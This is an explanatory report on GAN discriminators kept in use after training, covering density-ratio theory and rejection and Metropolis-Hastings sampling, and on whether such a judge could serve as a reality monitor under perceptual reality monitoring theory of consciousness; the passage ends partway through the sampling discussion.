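# Generative models that keep a real-versus-generated judge running after training

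## What does a discriminator do, and why is it usually discarded after training?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce new data, most often images, by training two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples. The discriminator receives a mixture of real examples and generated samples, and estimates the probability that each is real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. After training, developers usually keep the generator and delete the discriminator.

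Some designs keep the discriminator, or another component that scores samples, and run it at inference time, when people use the trained model. Engineers do this mainly to get better samples, but the practice also bears on a question about consciousness. Perceptual reality monitoring theory holds that a perception is conscious when an internal monitor marks it as a reliable reflection of the world now, and a discriminator that keeps running looks at first sight like such a monitor. How close the resemblance is depends on what the discriminator's score measures, which the mathematics of GAN training defines fairly exactly.

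### The two networks and their game

The generator G takes a latent variable z, a vector of random numbers drawn from a fixed distribution, and computes a sample G(z). The samples it produces from many such vectors define a probability distribution p_g. Nobody can write down a formula for p_g, and the generator produces images without calculating how probable they are. The discriminator D takes an image x and returns a number between 0 and 1, where a high number means "real".

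Both networks train on one quantity, which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's updates push down:

min over G, max over D:  V(D, G) = E_x log D(x) + E_z log(1 − D(G(z)))

Here E_x is the average over real data and E_z is the average over random draws of z. The first term rises when real images score high, and the second rises when generated images score low. The generator affects only the second term. It never receives a real image, so it learns about real images only through the discriminator's gradient, which measures how each small change in the generator's output would change the score.

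Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. In each round, the program draws a batch of random vectors and a batch of real images, then moves the discriminator's weights one step in the direction that raises V. It does this k times, and Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, which takes the least computation. The program then draws new random vectors and moves the generator's weights one step in the direction that lowers V. Training the discriminator to its optimum in every round would take too much computation, and the discriminator would overfit on a finite dataset.

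Early in training, the generator's output is so poor that the discriminator rejects it with near certainty. In that region log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat, so minimising it gives the generator very little gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which gives much stronger early gradients and keeps the same fixed point of the game.

### What an ideal discriminator computes

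Suppose the generator stays fixed and D may be any function at all, free of the limits of a real network. V is then a sum (strictly, an integral) over all possible images x of

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

where p_data is the distribution of real data. Since D may take a separate value at every x, one can maximise each contribution on its own. Write a for p_data(x), b for p_g(x) and y for D(x). The derivative of a log y + b log(1 − y) is a/y − b/(1 − y), which equals zero at y = a/(a + b), and this point is a maximum. So the ideal discriminator is

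D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

A typical discriminator first computes an unbounded number, the logit ℓ(x), and then squashes it into a probability with the formula D(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ(x))). Rearranging gives e^ℓ = D / (1 − D). For the ideal discriminator, D* / (1 − D*) is simply p_data / p_g, and therefore

ℓ*(x) = log( p_data(x) / p_g(x) )

The ratio inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which measures how much more probable an image is under the real data than under the generator. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, wrote out this step because they wanted to use the ratio after training. An image three times as probable under the real data as under the generator gets D* = 0.75 and a logit of about 1.1, while one three times as probable under the generator gets 0.25 and about −1.1.

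An ordinary classifier that compares real and generated photographs, if trained well enough, yields the ratio of a photograph's probability densities under the two distributions. This is useful because neither density is available by itself. Methods that keep a discriminator at inference time rely on this ratio.

The ideal score of an image depends on which generator the discriminator trained against, because the ratio behind the score has the generator's probability of producing that image in its denominator. A blurred photograph scores high if the generator rarely makes blurred pictures, but low if the discriminator trained against a generator that often makes them.

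Putting D* back into V shows where the game should end. Goodfellow and colleagues obtained

V(D*, G) = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_data, p_g)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a measure of the difference between two distributions. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical. The generator's best possible result is thus to reproduce the data distribution exactly. At that point p_g = p_data, the formula for D* gives 1/2 for every image, and every logit is zero. The ideal discriminator can then do no better than toss a coin.

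### Why a trained discriminator still holds information

In practice, training stops short of that point. The convergence proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that each update changes the generator's distribution directly. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this condition as both players updating "directly in function space". Real training adjusts the weights of finite networks, with no guarantee of reaching the equilibrium.

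Azadi and colleagues suggested several reasons why a discriminator might still contain useful information that training did not pass on to the generator. The networks have limited capacity, modeling a distribution may be harder than noticing that a model of it is off, and people may stop training early to save computation. Azadi and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks* (Turner, Hung and colleagues, 2018) relies on the same premise, that discriminators often estimate density ratios better than generators produce samples, and cites only a web tutorial for it. More convincing, though indirect, support comes from both teams' results. Filtering a GAN's output with discriminator scores improved its measured quality, which would be impossible if the scores were 1/2 everywhere.

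Azadi and colleagues gave reasons not to train a discriminator to its limit before using it. On large datasets, the images a generator can make barely overlap with those in the data, so an ideal discriminator would give almost every generated image a density ratio of zero and could not rank the good ones above the bad. A finite dataset makes the problem worse, because a fully optimised discriminator would accept only the training images. The discriminators that work are therefore imperfect ones that training has kept smooth enough to grade images an ideal classifier would reject. Azadi and colleagues admitted that their best argument for this approximation was that it seemed to work.

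### Discriminators that also see the latent variable

An ordinary discriminator receives only data. In 2016, two groups independently built a version that also receives latent variables. Dumoulin, Belghazi and colleagues (2016) described theirs in *Adversarially Learned Inference*, and Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl (2016), who called their model BiGAN, described theirs in *Adversarial Feature Learning*. Both groups added a third network, the encoder, which reverses the generator's direction by mapping an image to a latent vector. The discriminator is given either a real image with the vector the encoder assigned to it, or a random vector with the image the generator made from it, and is trained to tell which process produced the pair.

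The earlier derivation carries over. If q(x, z) is the distribution of the encoder's pairs and p(x, z) that of the generator's, the ideal joint discriminator is q(x, z) / (q(x, z) + p(x, z)), and it too falls to 1/2 when the two match. Where all the densities exist, its logit splits into two parts:

log( q(x, z) / p(x, z) ) = log( p_data(x) / p_g(x) ) + log( q(z | x) / p(z | x) )

The first part is the ordinary discriminator's logit. The second compares the latent vectors the encoder assigns to an image with the vectors the generator would have made it from. A generated image that looks flawless may therefore still be detectable from its pairing with a latent vector, because the encoder would never have matched the two.

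Donahue and colleagues used this to prove that the encoder and generator must learn to undo each other. Suppose both are deterministic. If the encoder maps x to z but the generator does not map z back to x, the pair can only have come from the encoder, and an ideal discriminator scores it 1. If the generator maps z to x but the encoder does not map x back to z, the pair can only have come from the generator, and the score is 0. The discriminator is uncertain only when both mappings hold. In their experiments, the two networks were approximate inverses but rarely exact ones.

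The joint discriminator is closer to a monitor of internal states than an ordinary discriminator is, because part of its input is a hidden vector. Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, took it as a model of the brain. In the 2016 papers, it was only a means of training a good encoder.

### Why developers drop it

The discriminator is discarded mainly because sampling doesn't require it. Drawing a sample means passing one random vector through the generator, and *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes standard sampling as happening "without the involvement of the discriminator". Speed was one of the original attractions of GANs, and running a second network during sampling makes them slower.

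The extra memory and computation needed to keep a discriminator depend on how it is used. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) compares designs in which each network has roughly 23 to 25 million weights, so keeping the discriminator would about double the memory. Computation can grow far more. In most of their experiments, Turner and colleagues' sampler generated and scored candidates over 640 rounds to produce a single image. They recommended it for cases where quality matters more than speed.

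A discriminator's scores may also be unreliable as probabilities. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the images it scores at 0.8, about 80% are real. Calculating a density ratio from the scores requires good calibration, but training a generator does not, because a discriminator with distorted probabilities can still push the generator in the right direction. Turner and colleagues checked calibration on images held back from training. They subtracted the sum of the predicted probabilities from the number of real images, then divided by the spread expected from chance to get a score, Z. For a calibrated discriminator, Z should stay between −3.35 and 3.35 over a whole 60-epoch run with 95% confidence. For an early convolutional GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Z ranged from −77.57 to 48.98.

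Fitting a simple correction curve to the scores on held-out images narrowed the range of Z to −2.91 to 3.60. But Z is a weak test because it uses only totals, so errors in opposite directions cancel. A discriminator that returned 1/2 for every image would pass it on an even mixture of real and generated images. Turner and colleagues saw something similar on a dataset of faces, where a period of unstable training produced classifiers they called trivially calibrated.

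Many GAN discriminators do not output a probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Azadi and colleagues used a model trained with a hinge loss, which yields only a score. They had to add a new final layer and train it on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images before they could apply the density-ratio formula. *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) criticized methods of this kind for relying heavily on an optimal discriminator, because such optimality "is hard to guarantee in practice".

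### Discriminators in 2025 and 2026

Researchers usually compare image generators on two automatic measures. For the Inception Score, they run generated images through Inception, a pre-trained classifier. The score is high when the classifier assigns each image confidently to one class and the images as a whole cover many classes, and higher is better. For the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), they pass real and generated images through an Inception network, fit a Gaussian to each set's features, and measure the distance between the two Gaussians. A lower FID is better.

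Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise over many steps, have displaced GANs in most large-scale image and video generation. Huang and colleagues argued that the GAN's reputation for unstable training comes largely from outdated losses and network designs. They used a relativistic loss, which depends only on the difference between the discriminator's scores for a real image and a generated one, and added penalties on how steeply the score changes around both kinds of image. On a test set with 1,000 distinct types of image, a small network with these penalties produced 693 types with the classic loss and all 1,000 with the relativistic loss. On FFHQ, a dataset of face photographs, their full model improved on StyleGAN2, the older GAN they started from, with an FID of 2.75 compared with 3.78. They did not test it on high-resolution ImageNet or on text-to-image generation.

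Their system makes an image with one pass through the generator and does not keep the discriminator. Keeping it would take some extra work because a relativistic loss trains the discriminator to judge which of two images is real, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change that judgment. Even an ideal discriminator trained this way gives the logarithm of the density ratio only up to an unknown constant, so you can't tell from a single score whether an image is more probable under the data or under the generator.

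The other main use is to speed up diffusion models. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) took a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters that makes images and video, and continued its training as a GAN, with a second 8-billion-parameter network as the discriminator. The resulting model makes a two-second high-definition clip in a single step, which takes about two seconds on one H100 graphics processor, excluding the final decoding into pixels. The original model needs many steps, but with 25 steps it still does better on structure and on following the text prompt. The discriminator is not used after training. Even between the image and video stages of training, Lin and colleagues carried over only the generator and reset the discriminator to the original diffusion weights.

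In three papers from 2026, the discriminator also acts through the training loss, and the product is the generator. *Stable Audio 3* uses a relativistic discriminator to turn a pre-trained audio model into a one-step generator. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* adds a hinge-loss discriminator to the training of diffusion models that have already converged. *ROAD* trains one-step text-to-image generators with an adversarial loss alone.

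*Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) is an exception because it keeps the discriminator in the sampler. The discriminator compares proposed latent variables with the distribution they should follow given the data, and the density ratio it estimates sets the probability that the sampler accepts each proposal. The discriminator's accuracy is therefore crucial to the results, but the paper reports that training it for a few epochs between the other updates, typically 5 to 10, was enough.

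## What does perceptual reality monitoring theory require of a discriminator?

Perceptual reality monitoring theory (PRM) begins with the problem that neurons that represent a face also fire when no face is in view. The philosopher Michel, in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, gives three examples of activity without a matching stimulus. Neurons fire spontaneously, and face-selective neurons can do so as fast as when a person looks at a face. While you hold in memory several objects that have left the screen, researchers can read their identities and positions from activity in your visual areas. And when you expect a stimulus, its representation can become active before the stimulus appears. In each case you would be wrong to believe that the thing represented is in front of you.

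Imagination creates the same problem. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, consider how a brain might avoid it. A separate system for imagining would prevent confusion, but it would have to duplicate everything perception has learned about how objects look, move and taste. Copying only the current representation wouldn't work either, because the copy would lack the learned connections needed to predict what happens next, just as a photograph of a video game doesn't show how the game will continue. Imagining with the perceptual system solves this, and brain imaging and single-neuron recordings suggest that people do so. But then activity in that system isn't enough to tell whether anything is really there.

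### From neural signal to belief

In PRM, a mechanism between perception and belief sorts sensory activity by origin and reliability. Michel calls it the "discriminator", after GANs, and treats the sensory systems as generators. "Reality monitor" is a less confusing name, because the mechanism must do several things that a GAN discriminator does not.

The monitor receives only some of the brain's signals. Weak or brief activity may not trigger it, and some cells, such as those that carry signals out of the eye, don't feed into it directly. The signals it does receive come from the outside world, from noise in the brain, or from top-down activity such as imagery and expectation.

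To tell these apart, the monitor probably combines several cues. Michel thinks the most important is the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how far current activity rises above its usual background level. To use it, the monitor has to estimate that background. It probably can't track noise exactly across the whole perceptual system, so it has to rely on assumptions, which can be wrong.

Control is another cue. A signal that changes with your intentions is more likely to be self-generated, although you also change what you see whenever you move your eyes. Predictability helps too, because involuntary internal signals are usually less predictable than signals from the world. Dijkstra and colleagues add sensory richness, but argue that neither richness nor control separates imagination from perception in every case, because some mental images are detailed, some arise involuntarily, and attention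 gives people control over perception as well. They conclude that the brain must weigh the cues flexibly, according to the task.

Michel's main hypothesis is that the monitor's output contains a pointer. In a computer, a pointer is a symbol that gives the memory address of some information without copying it. Suppose the activity that represents a red dot has the address 101. The monitor's output would then amount to "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated". The activity at 101 is a first-order representation because it is about the dot, while the output is a higher-order representation because it is about that activity. The output doesn't need to represent redness or roundness again, because other parts of the brain can follow the pointer to find them.

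The system that forms beliefs is one part that follows the pointer. If the monitor has marked the activity at 101 as reliable, the person becomes strongly disposed to believe that there is a red dot. This disposition remains even if the person knows better and rejects the belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal after you have measured them. Philosophers call this pull of perception towards belief its assertoric force, and Michel explains it by the monitor's function of indicating what to believe about the world now.

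According to PRM, this process makes the difference between conscious and unconscious perception. Suppose your visual system represents the red dot normally, but a fault prevents that activity from triggering the monitor. You would not be aware of seeing the dot or inclined to believe it was there, though the information might still affect you in other ways. Michel argues that you would see the dot only unconsciously.

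### What the theory took from GANs

Gershman made a similar proposal to explain a puzzle about wallpaper. When you face a wallpapered wall, the pattern seems sharp even at the edge of your vision, where your eyes pick up little detail. You may be just as sure that the wallpaper continues behind your head, but you don't seem to see it there. So strength of belief can't be what makes an experience feel real. Gershman suggested that the visual system acts as a generator and that people experience the content that a discriminator classifies as real. On this account, simulations of the edge of the visual field are convincing enough to be classified as real, unlike simulations of what lies behind the head.

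Gershman assigned the discriminator's role to a region at the front of the prefrontal cortex, near the midline, which becomes active when people judge whether they earlier saw an object or imagined it. He also used the model to explain delusions. A faulty generator could produce abnormal content, and a faulty discriminator could accept it as real. The proposal is a way of organising existing findings, and he called the discussion "rampantly speculative".

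The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau developed PRM over the same period, in a 2019 paper and a 2022 book, *In Consciousness We Trust*. His earlier work, from 2008 onwards, linked consciousness to the brain's estimate of its own noise. The GAN comparison supplied a model for a more general mechanism that sorts imagery and memory as well as noise. Lau and Michel also put more weight than Gershman did on what happens when the discriminator's judgment reaches a system for general reasoning and belief.

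When GAN training succeeds completely, the ideal discriminator can only guess whether an input is real or generated. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a 2026 paper on altered states of consciousness, describes this end point and still interprets the discriminator as a model of reality monitoring. The comparison fails here, because a person whose brain reached that point could no longer tell an imagined tiger from a real one. A reality monitor must always be able to tell imagination from perception, so either imagery must stay noticeably different from perception, or the monitor must have evidence about origin besides the content of the image.

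### Experiments on imagination and reality

Imagery is usually weaker than perception, and the brain might simply use this difference to tell the two apart. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested this with an online experiment that asked each participant the critical question only once, because people who know that real stimuli may appear start looking for them, which changes their judgments.

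Participants looked at flickering visual noise and imagined a grating, a striped pattern tilted left or right. After each of ten trials, they rated the vividness of their imagery from 1 to 5. On the tenth, without warning, a faint real grating gradually appeared in the noise. For some participants it matched the one they were imagining, and for others it tilted the opposite way. All participants then said whether there had been a grating on the screen or they had only imagined one.

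Dijkstra and Fleming compared three models. Let X be the strength of the signal from the screen, V the strength of the imagined signal, and P the total on which the judgment depends. In every model, a person judges the grating real if P exceeds a reality threshold T. For matching gratings, the models differ as follows, where α is a weight on the stimulus:

- Separation: P = X. Imagery has no effect on the judgment.
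- Suppression: P = αX − V. The brain discounts sensory activity that matches what the person intends to imagine.
- Mixing: P = V + αX. Imagery and perception add up to one signal, which also determines how vivid the imagery seems.

The suppression model comes from an experiment that Mary Cheves West Perky published in 1910. She secretly projected pictures onto the spot where her participants were imagining the same objects, and all of them mistook the pictures for their own mental images. If the model is right, people should be less likely to recognize a real grating as real when they are imagining a matching one.

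The opposite happened in a final sample of 272 people, who judged the grating real 41% of the time when it matched their imagery and 25% of the time when it did not. Among those with matching gratings, people who judged the grating real also reported more vivid imagery on that trial, averaging 3.12 against 2.16 for those who did not. Only the mixing model predicts both results. In a second experiment, with 339 people, no grating ever appeared, so participants could not have been rating a real stimulus by mistake. Those who wrongly reported a grating still gave higher vividness ratings than those who did not, 2.80 against 2.29.

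These results count against intention as the main cue, at least for visual imagery. All the participants knew they were imagining on purpose, but they still did not discount the matching signal. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that Perky's result may have been due to chance in a small sample, or that people in 1910 had a higher threshold because they rarely saw projected images. Control may still contribute. A project listed in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, tests whether the brain infers reality from a strong signal combined with low cognitive control.

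One weakness of the experiment is that Dijkstra and Fleming excluded 128 of the 400 people they recruited for the first part, including 73 who could barely tell the gratings apart and 36 who reported the wrong one. Another is that each participant had only one critical trial, so the comparison is between different people. Among participants with matching gratings, those who mistook the real grating for imagination had reported more vivid imagery on the earlier trials (2.48 against 2.11), whereas the simple model, in which everyone shares a single threshold, predicts that vivid imagers will say "real" more often. Dijkstra and Fleming propose that vivid imagery makes it harder to set a good threshold, which implies that thresholds vary from person to person.

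They also reanalysed brain scans of 35 people. Activity in three areas towards the front of the brain, including the anterior insula, rose with both the vividness of imagery and the visibility of real stimuli. A classifier trained to tell strong from weak experiences in one condition was 52% to 53% accurate in the other, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*. Participants lay in a scanner, imagined a left- or right-tilted pattern and reported whether a pattern was really on the screen. One was there exactly half the time, according to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*. Again, participants were more likely to report a pattern when they imagined the one they were looking for, even on trials without one. Activity in the fusiform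 gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, reflected the combined strength of imagery and perception. Fluctuations in this activity predicted on which trials participants confused imagination with reality, and interacted with a frontal network that encoded the yes-or-no judgment. The researchers think the anterior insula, part of that network, compares the signal with the threshold.

This looks a lot like PRM's division of labour. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, describe the fusiform signals as ones that higher brain regions monitor. But the evidence is correlational, and Dijkstra told Scientific American that stimulating the fusiform gyrus to test for a causal effect is a long-term plan. The task also required a report on every trial, so it can't settle the long-standing objection to prefrontal theories that frontal activity may come from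 making reports rather than from perceiving.

A larger limitation is that none of these experiments tests PRM's claim about consciousness. Participants consciously experienced their imagery whether or not they took it for real, so the results concern judgments of reality and leave open what makes an experience conscious. The results also fit a rival, higher-order state space theory, which treats awareness as an inference about whether the perceptual system represents anything and needs no special signal for reality beyond vividness. *How does your brain know what's real?* (Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues, 2026) reports early work from a collaboration designed to decide between such theories. The team searched two public sets of brain scans for regions whose activity differs between perception and imagination regardless of the object. They found candidates in the prefrontal, parietal and occipital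 cortex but have not yet tested whether any carries the separate reality signal that PRM predicts.

Vividness alone probably doesn't determine whether people judge an experience to be real. *Imagery*, a 2026 paper on how mental images interfere with perception, points out that people can vividly imagine impossible objects without believing in them, so plausibility and controllability must matter too.

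### Blindsight and other errors of monitoring

PRM's explanation of blindsight bears more directly on consciousness. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet can respond correctly to objects there. Michel attributes this to an outdated estimate of noise. As an invented example, suppose background activity averaged 10 units before the injury, a visible object raised it to 20, and the monitor accepted anything above 15. After the injury, the background drops to 4 and an object raises activity only to 10. The difference between 4 and 10 can still guide a response, but if the threshold stays at 15, the monitor rejects every signal.

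Other theories explain the same patients differently. On recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to feedback within the visual system, the injury destroys part of the feedback loop. On global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to broadcasting information across the brain, the surviving signals may be too weak to trigger the broadcast. A more sceptical view is that the patients retain faint conscious vision but are reluctant to call it seeing. Like Michel, sceptics appeal to an overly strict threshold, but they place it in the patient's decision about what to report rather than in an automatic monitor.

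Michel points out that blindsight patients are also bad at betting on their own correct answers, as one would expect if the monitor supplies the information behind confidence. This doesn't rule out the sceptical view, because someone who hesitates to report a faint experience may also hesitate to bet on it. A clearer test of the noise explanation would be whether patients recover awareness when their monitor has a chance to learn the new background level.

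The opposite error should make people see too much. When the visual cortex happens to be more excitable just before a stimulus, people report more stimuli that aren't there and give higher visibility ratings even when their accuracy hasn't improved. In one experiment, injecting noise into the visual cortex made people less accurate but more confident. A monitor that keeps using an average noise level would produce this pattern because it would mistake some of the extra noise for signal.

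Michel also discusses cases in which the monitor rejects a real stimulus. If a projector on a contact lens keeps an image fixed on the retina, the image usually fades from view. Things in the world don't normally follow your eye movements, so a signal that does is probably not from outside. Sensory adaptation contributes to the fading but doesn't fully explain it, according to a review Michel cites. The explanation fits PRM, but the mechanism responsible could be different from the one that sorts imagery from perception.

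### The problem of conscious imagery

Imagining an apple is a conscious experience, yet a monitor that works properly should mark the apple as unreal. If only states marked as reliable reflections of the world are conscious, imagery should be unconscious.

One reply is that the pointer matters more than the label. Michel counts a state as conscious when the monitor sends the belief system a pointer to it, and the monitor can output "101 is internally generated" as well as "101 reflects the world as it is right now". An imagined apple could then be conscious under a different label from a seen one, which would explain why imagining feels different from seeing. But Michel also says that visual areas can hold remembered items without any corresponding experience. Those items are internally generated too, so the theory has to explain why the monitor sends a pointer for an imagined apple but not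 for a remembered one.

The other reply is that imagery carries a little assertoric force of its own, but normally too little to produce belief. Some experiments seem to support this. *Mistaking imagination for reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues, 2021) found in three experiments that people who imagined a grating became more ready to report that grating, whether or not they expected it. *Imagery adds stimulus-specific sensory evidence to perceptual detection* (Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming, 2022) found that with matching imagery, people needed less of a real grating before they reported one. But both results could arise before the monitor does anything, if imagery adds to the sensory signal. They don't show that an imagined apple, by itself, makes people any more inclined to believe an apple is there.

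The first reply weakens the theory less, and it affects what to look for in a machine. A working monitor must be able to label content as either real or internally generated, and the second label must have its own effects on the system. If a component merely deleted everything it marked as unreal, the system would have no usable imagination.

### Indicators for artificial systems

In 2023, a group of researchers derived a list of indicators of consciousness in AI from neuroscientific theories. Each indicator is a property that would make a system a better candidate for consciousness if the theory behind it is correct. Four of them come from higher-order theories, with PRM as the main source:

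- HOT-1: the system's perceptual modules are generative, noisy or open to top-down influence.
- HOT-2: a metacognitive monitor distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise.
- HOT-3: a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions guides the agent, and has a strong disposition to update its beliefs to fit the monitor's output.
- HOT-4: sparse and smooth coding gives the system a "quality space".

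HOT-1 ensures that the monitor has something to sort, HOT-2 describes the monitor itself, and HOT-3 covers assertoric force. PRM's proponents stress HOT-3 when they deny that current AI satisfies their theory, though Lau has suggested that GANs may have HOT-1 and HOT-2.

HOT-4 instead concerns why conscious states feel the way they do. According to quality space theory, red looks more like pink than like green because the perceiver finds red and pink harder to tell apart. Michel illustrates this with a robot whose sensors for red and blue give nearly identical signals. Its monitor would output the same pointer for both, and the robot might say that it knew the surfaces had different names but they looked the same. Deep neural networks already represent things in smooth spaces, so HOT-4 may be fairly easy to satisfy. It has little bearing on whether a discriminator works as a monitor.

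The journal paper *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) recommends using such indicators to adjust one's credence that a particular system is conscious. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) states HOT-3 in nearly its original terms and reports evidence for it in language models, but does not claim to settle whether they are conscious. The result depends heavily on the paper's definitions, which count any representation that emerges inside the model in response to an input as a belief, and the model's final output as an action. A model could satisfy these definitions without having anything like perception, whereas PRM is specifically about how perceptual signals gain their influence over belief.

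### Five requirements for a kept judge

Michel's account and the indicators yield five requirements for a discriminator or any other judge that keeps working after training. This five-part list is original to this report.

1. The judge runs during use.
2. It reads the system's own representations.
3. Those representations really differ in origin.
4. Its verdict refers to a particular representation.
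5. The verdict shapes belief and action.

A judge that met all five would count as a reality monitor. Whether the system was conscious would also depend on whether PRM is true and, by the theory's own standards, on whether the system met HOT-4.

The example of the red dot shows why the theory requires a judge that runs during use. The monitor had worked well until then, but the dot's activity fails to trigger it, so the dot is not consciously perceived. Similarly, a discriminator that shaped a generator's weights and was then removed does not judge anything the generator does later.

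Requirement 2 separates monitoring from ordinary classification. A monitor judges activity that already represents something for the system, whereas a program that labels some photographs as fake is making first-order judgments about objects in the world, however accurate it is. An image generator's finished samples are a borderline case. They come from inside the system, but if the system has no further use for them, they don't represent a scene for it the way activity in your visual cortex represents a room.

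To satisfy requirement 3, a discriminator must receive signals from different sources during use; having trained on both real and generated data is not enough. PRM's monitor receives signals from the world, from noise and from imagination, all in the same neural medium, and has to sort them by source as they arrive. If every state that reaches a discriminator comes from the generator, the discriminator can still rank those states by how realistic they are, but there is no difference in origin for it to detect.

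A verdict can refer to a representation without a literal pointer. A score stored beside the state it describes would be enough, provided that other parts of the system can identify that state and use its content. An average score for a whole batch of samples would not be enough. A general signal that something in the system is unreliable would also be insufficient, because it wouldn't identify what a belief system should doubt.

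Requirement 5 is the most demanding, since it presupposes an agent with beliefs. For PRM, the verdict has to change what the system takes to be the case, and through that its reasoning and its choice of actions. A filter that discards low-scoring pictures does not meet this requirement merely by changing what the user sees. The verdict must also be partly independent of the system's other beliefs. Michel's robot, told that there is nothing red in front of it, accepts this but reports that it still has the urge to believe otherwise. If this information alone removed the urge, the robot's verdicts would be ordinary opinions that it could revise, and they would lack assertoric force.

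## Can a discriminator improve a generator by rejecting its finished samples?

The simplest way to use a discriminator at inference time is to have it score each image the generator finishes, then discard some images based on their scores. This is based on rejection sampling, a standard statistical method for sampling from a difficult distribution by drawing samples from an easier one and rejecting some of them.

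In a GAN, the hard distribution is that of real data, p_data, and the easy one is the generator's, p_g. Let M be the largest value that the density ratio p_data(x) / p_g(x) takes over all images. The sampler draws an image x from the generator and accepts it with probability

a(x) = p_data(x) / (M × p_g(x))

Dividing by M keeps the acceptance probability a(x) at or below 1. The generator produces x with density p_g(x), so the density of producing and then accepting x is p_g(x) × a(x) = p_data(x) / M. The generator's density cancels, so the accepted images follow the real distribution exactly. On average, the sampler draws M images for each one it keeps.

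### From density ratio to decision

An ideal discriminator's logit is the logarithm of the ratio of real to generated density, so Azadi and colleagues used the logit to decide which samples to keep. Their method, discriminator rejection sampling, accepts a sample x with probability e^(ℓ(x) − ℓ_M), where ℓ(x) is the sample's logit and ℓ_M is the largest logit.

Suppose that real photographs are half cats and half dogs, while a generator makes 80% cats and 20% dogs. Each picture is flawless, so the only error is in the proportions. An ideal discriminator then leads to these numbers:

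| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real images | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of generated images | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Discriminator's output | 0.385 | 0.714 |
| Density ratio | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Acceptance probability | 0.25 | 1 |

Out of 1,000 generated images, the sampler keeps about 200 of the 800 cats and all 200 dogs, so the accepted images split evenly, as the real ones do. It keeps 40% of the images overall, which is 1/M for M = 2.5.

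Discarding every image whose density ratio is below some threshold may be simpler than random acceptance, but it can remove whole kinds of image. With a threshold of 1, it would remove all the cats, although half of the real photographs show cats. Azadi and colleagues tested thresholds on artificial points arranged in a grid of 25 clusters. The filtered points came from only 4 of the clusters, or from 20 if the discriminator had first received extra training. Random acceptance avoids this loss because it keeps some of the images that the generator makes too often.

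### What happens when the assumptions fail

The accepted images match the real distribution exactly only if the generator can produce everything in the data, the discriminator is ideal, and M, the maximum ratio of real to generated probability density, is known. None of these conditions holds for a GAN in practice. Azadi and colleagues estimated M from 10,000 generated samples and raised the estimate whenever a later sample scored higher. Samples processed before an increase were slightly too likely to be accepted, but increases were rare and small.

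The size of M caused more trouble. A few images with very high scores are enough to make the acceptance probability of everything else tiny. Of 20,000 generated samples that Azadi and colleagues examined, 98.9% had an acceptance probability below one in 10,000. They therefore replaced the exact rule with an adjustable one. It first computes

F(x) = ℓ(x) − ℓ_M − log(1 − e^(ℓ(x) − ℓ_M − ε)) − γ

and then accepts x with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−F(x))). The small constant ε only prevents numerical errors. With γ = 0, the formula gives back the exact rule. Any other γ multiplies the odds of acceptance by e^(−γ), so a negative value lets more images through.

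In the cat and dog example, setting γ to about −1.1 triples the odds of acceptance, so a cat's chance rises from 1/4 to 1/2, while dogs still always pass. The sampler now keeps 60% of its images, which saves computation, but two thirds of them are cats, so it corrects only part of the generator's error.

Azadi and colleagues set γ separately for each batch. On the grid of clusters, filtering raised the share of points close to a cluster centre from 70% to 90%, and both the filtered and unfiltered points reached an average of 24.8 of the 25 clusters. On ImageNet, the abstract reports that the Inception Score rose from 62.36 to 76.08 and the FID fell from 14.79 to 13.75, though the results table gives the final FID as 13.57.

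For a 2018 GAN, the Inception Score improved by 22% and the FID by only 7% or 8%. The FID is the better evidence here because, unlike the Inception Score, it compares the output with real images.

### Comparing images instead of finding a maximum

Turner and colleagues objected to both M and γ. The pilot run used to estimate M can miss the rare images with the highest ratios, and shifting the scores by γ makes the sampler draw from the wrong distribution even if the discriminator is perfect. Their alternative, the Metropolis-Hastings GAN, compares only two images at a time, so it doesn't need M.

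The sampler holds one current image x and draws a candidate x′ from the generator. Write r(x) for the estimated density ratio, D(x) / (1 − D(x)). The candidate replaces the current image with probability

min(1, r(x′) / r(x))

The sampler always accepts a candidate with a higher ratio than the current image, and sometimes accepts one with a lower ratio. If the current image is a cat, the sampler accepts any candidate, and 20% of candidates are dogs, so it has a 20% chance of switching to a dog. If the current image is a dog, 80% of candidates are cats and the sampler accepts a quarter of them, so it has a 20% chance of switching to a cat. Because the chance of switching is the same in both directions, a long run spends half its time on each.

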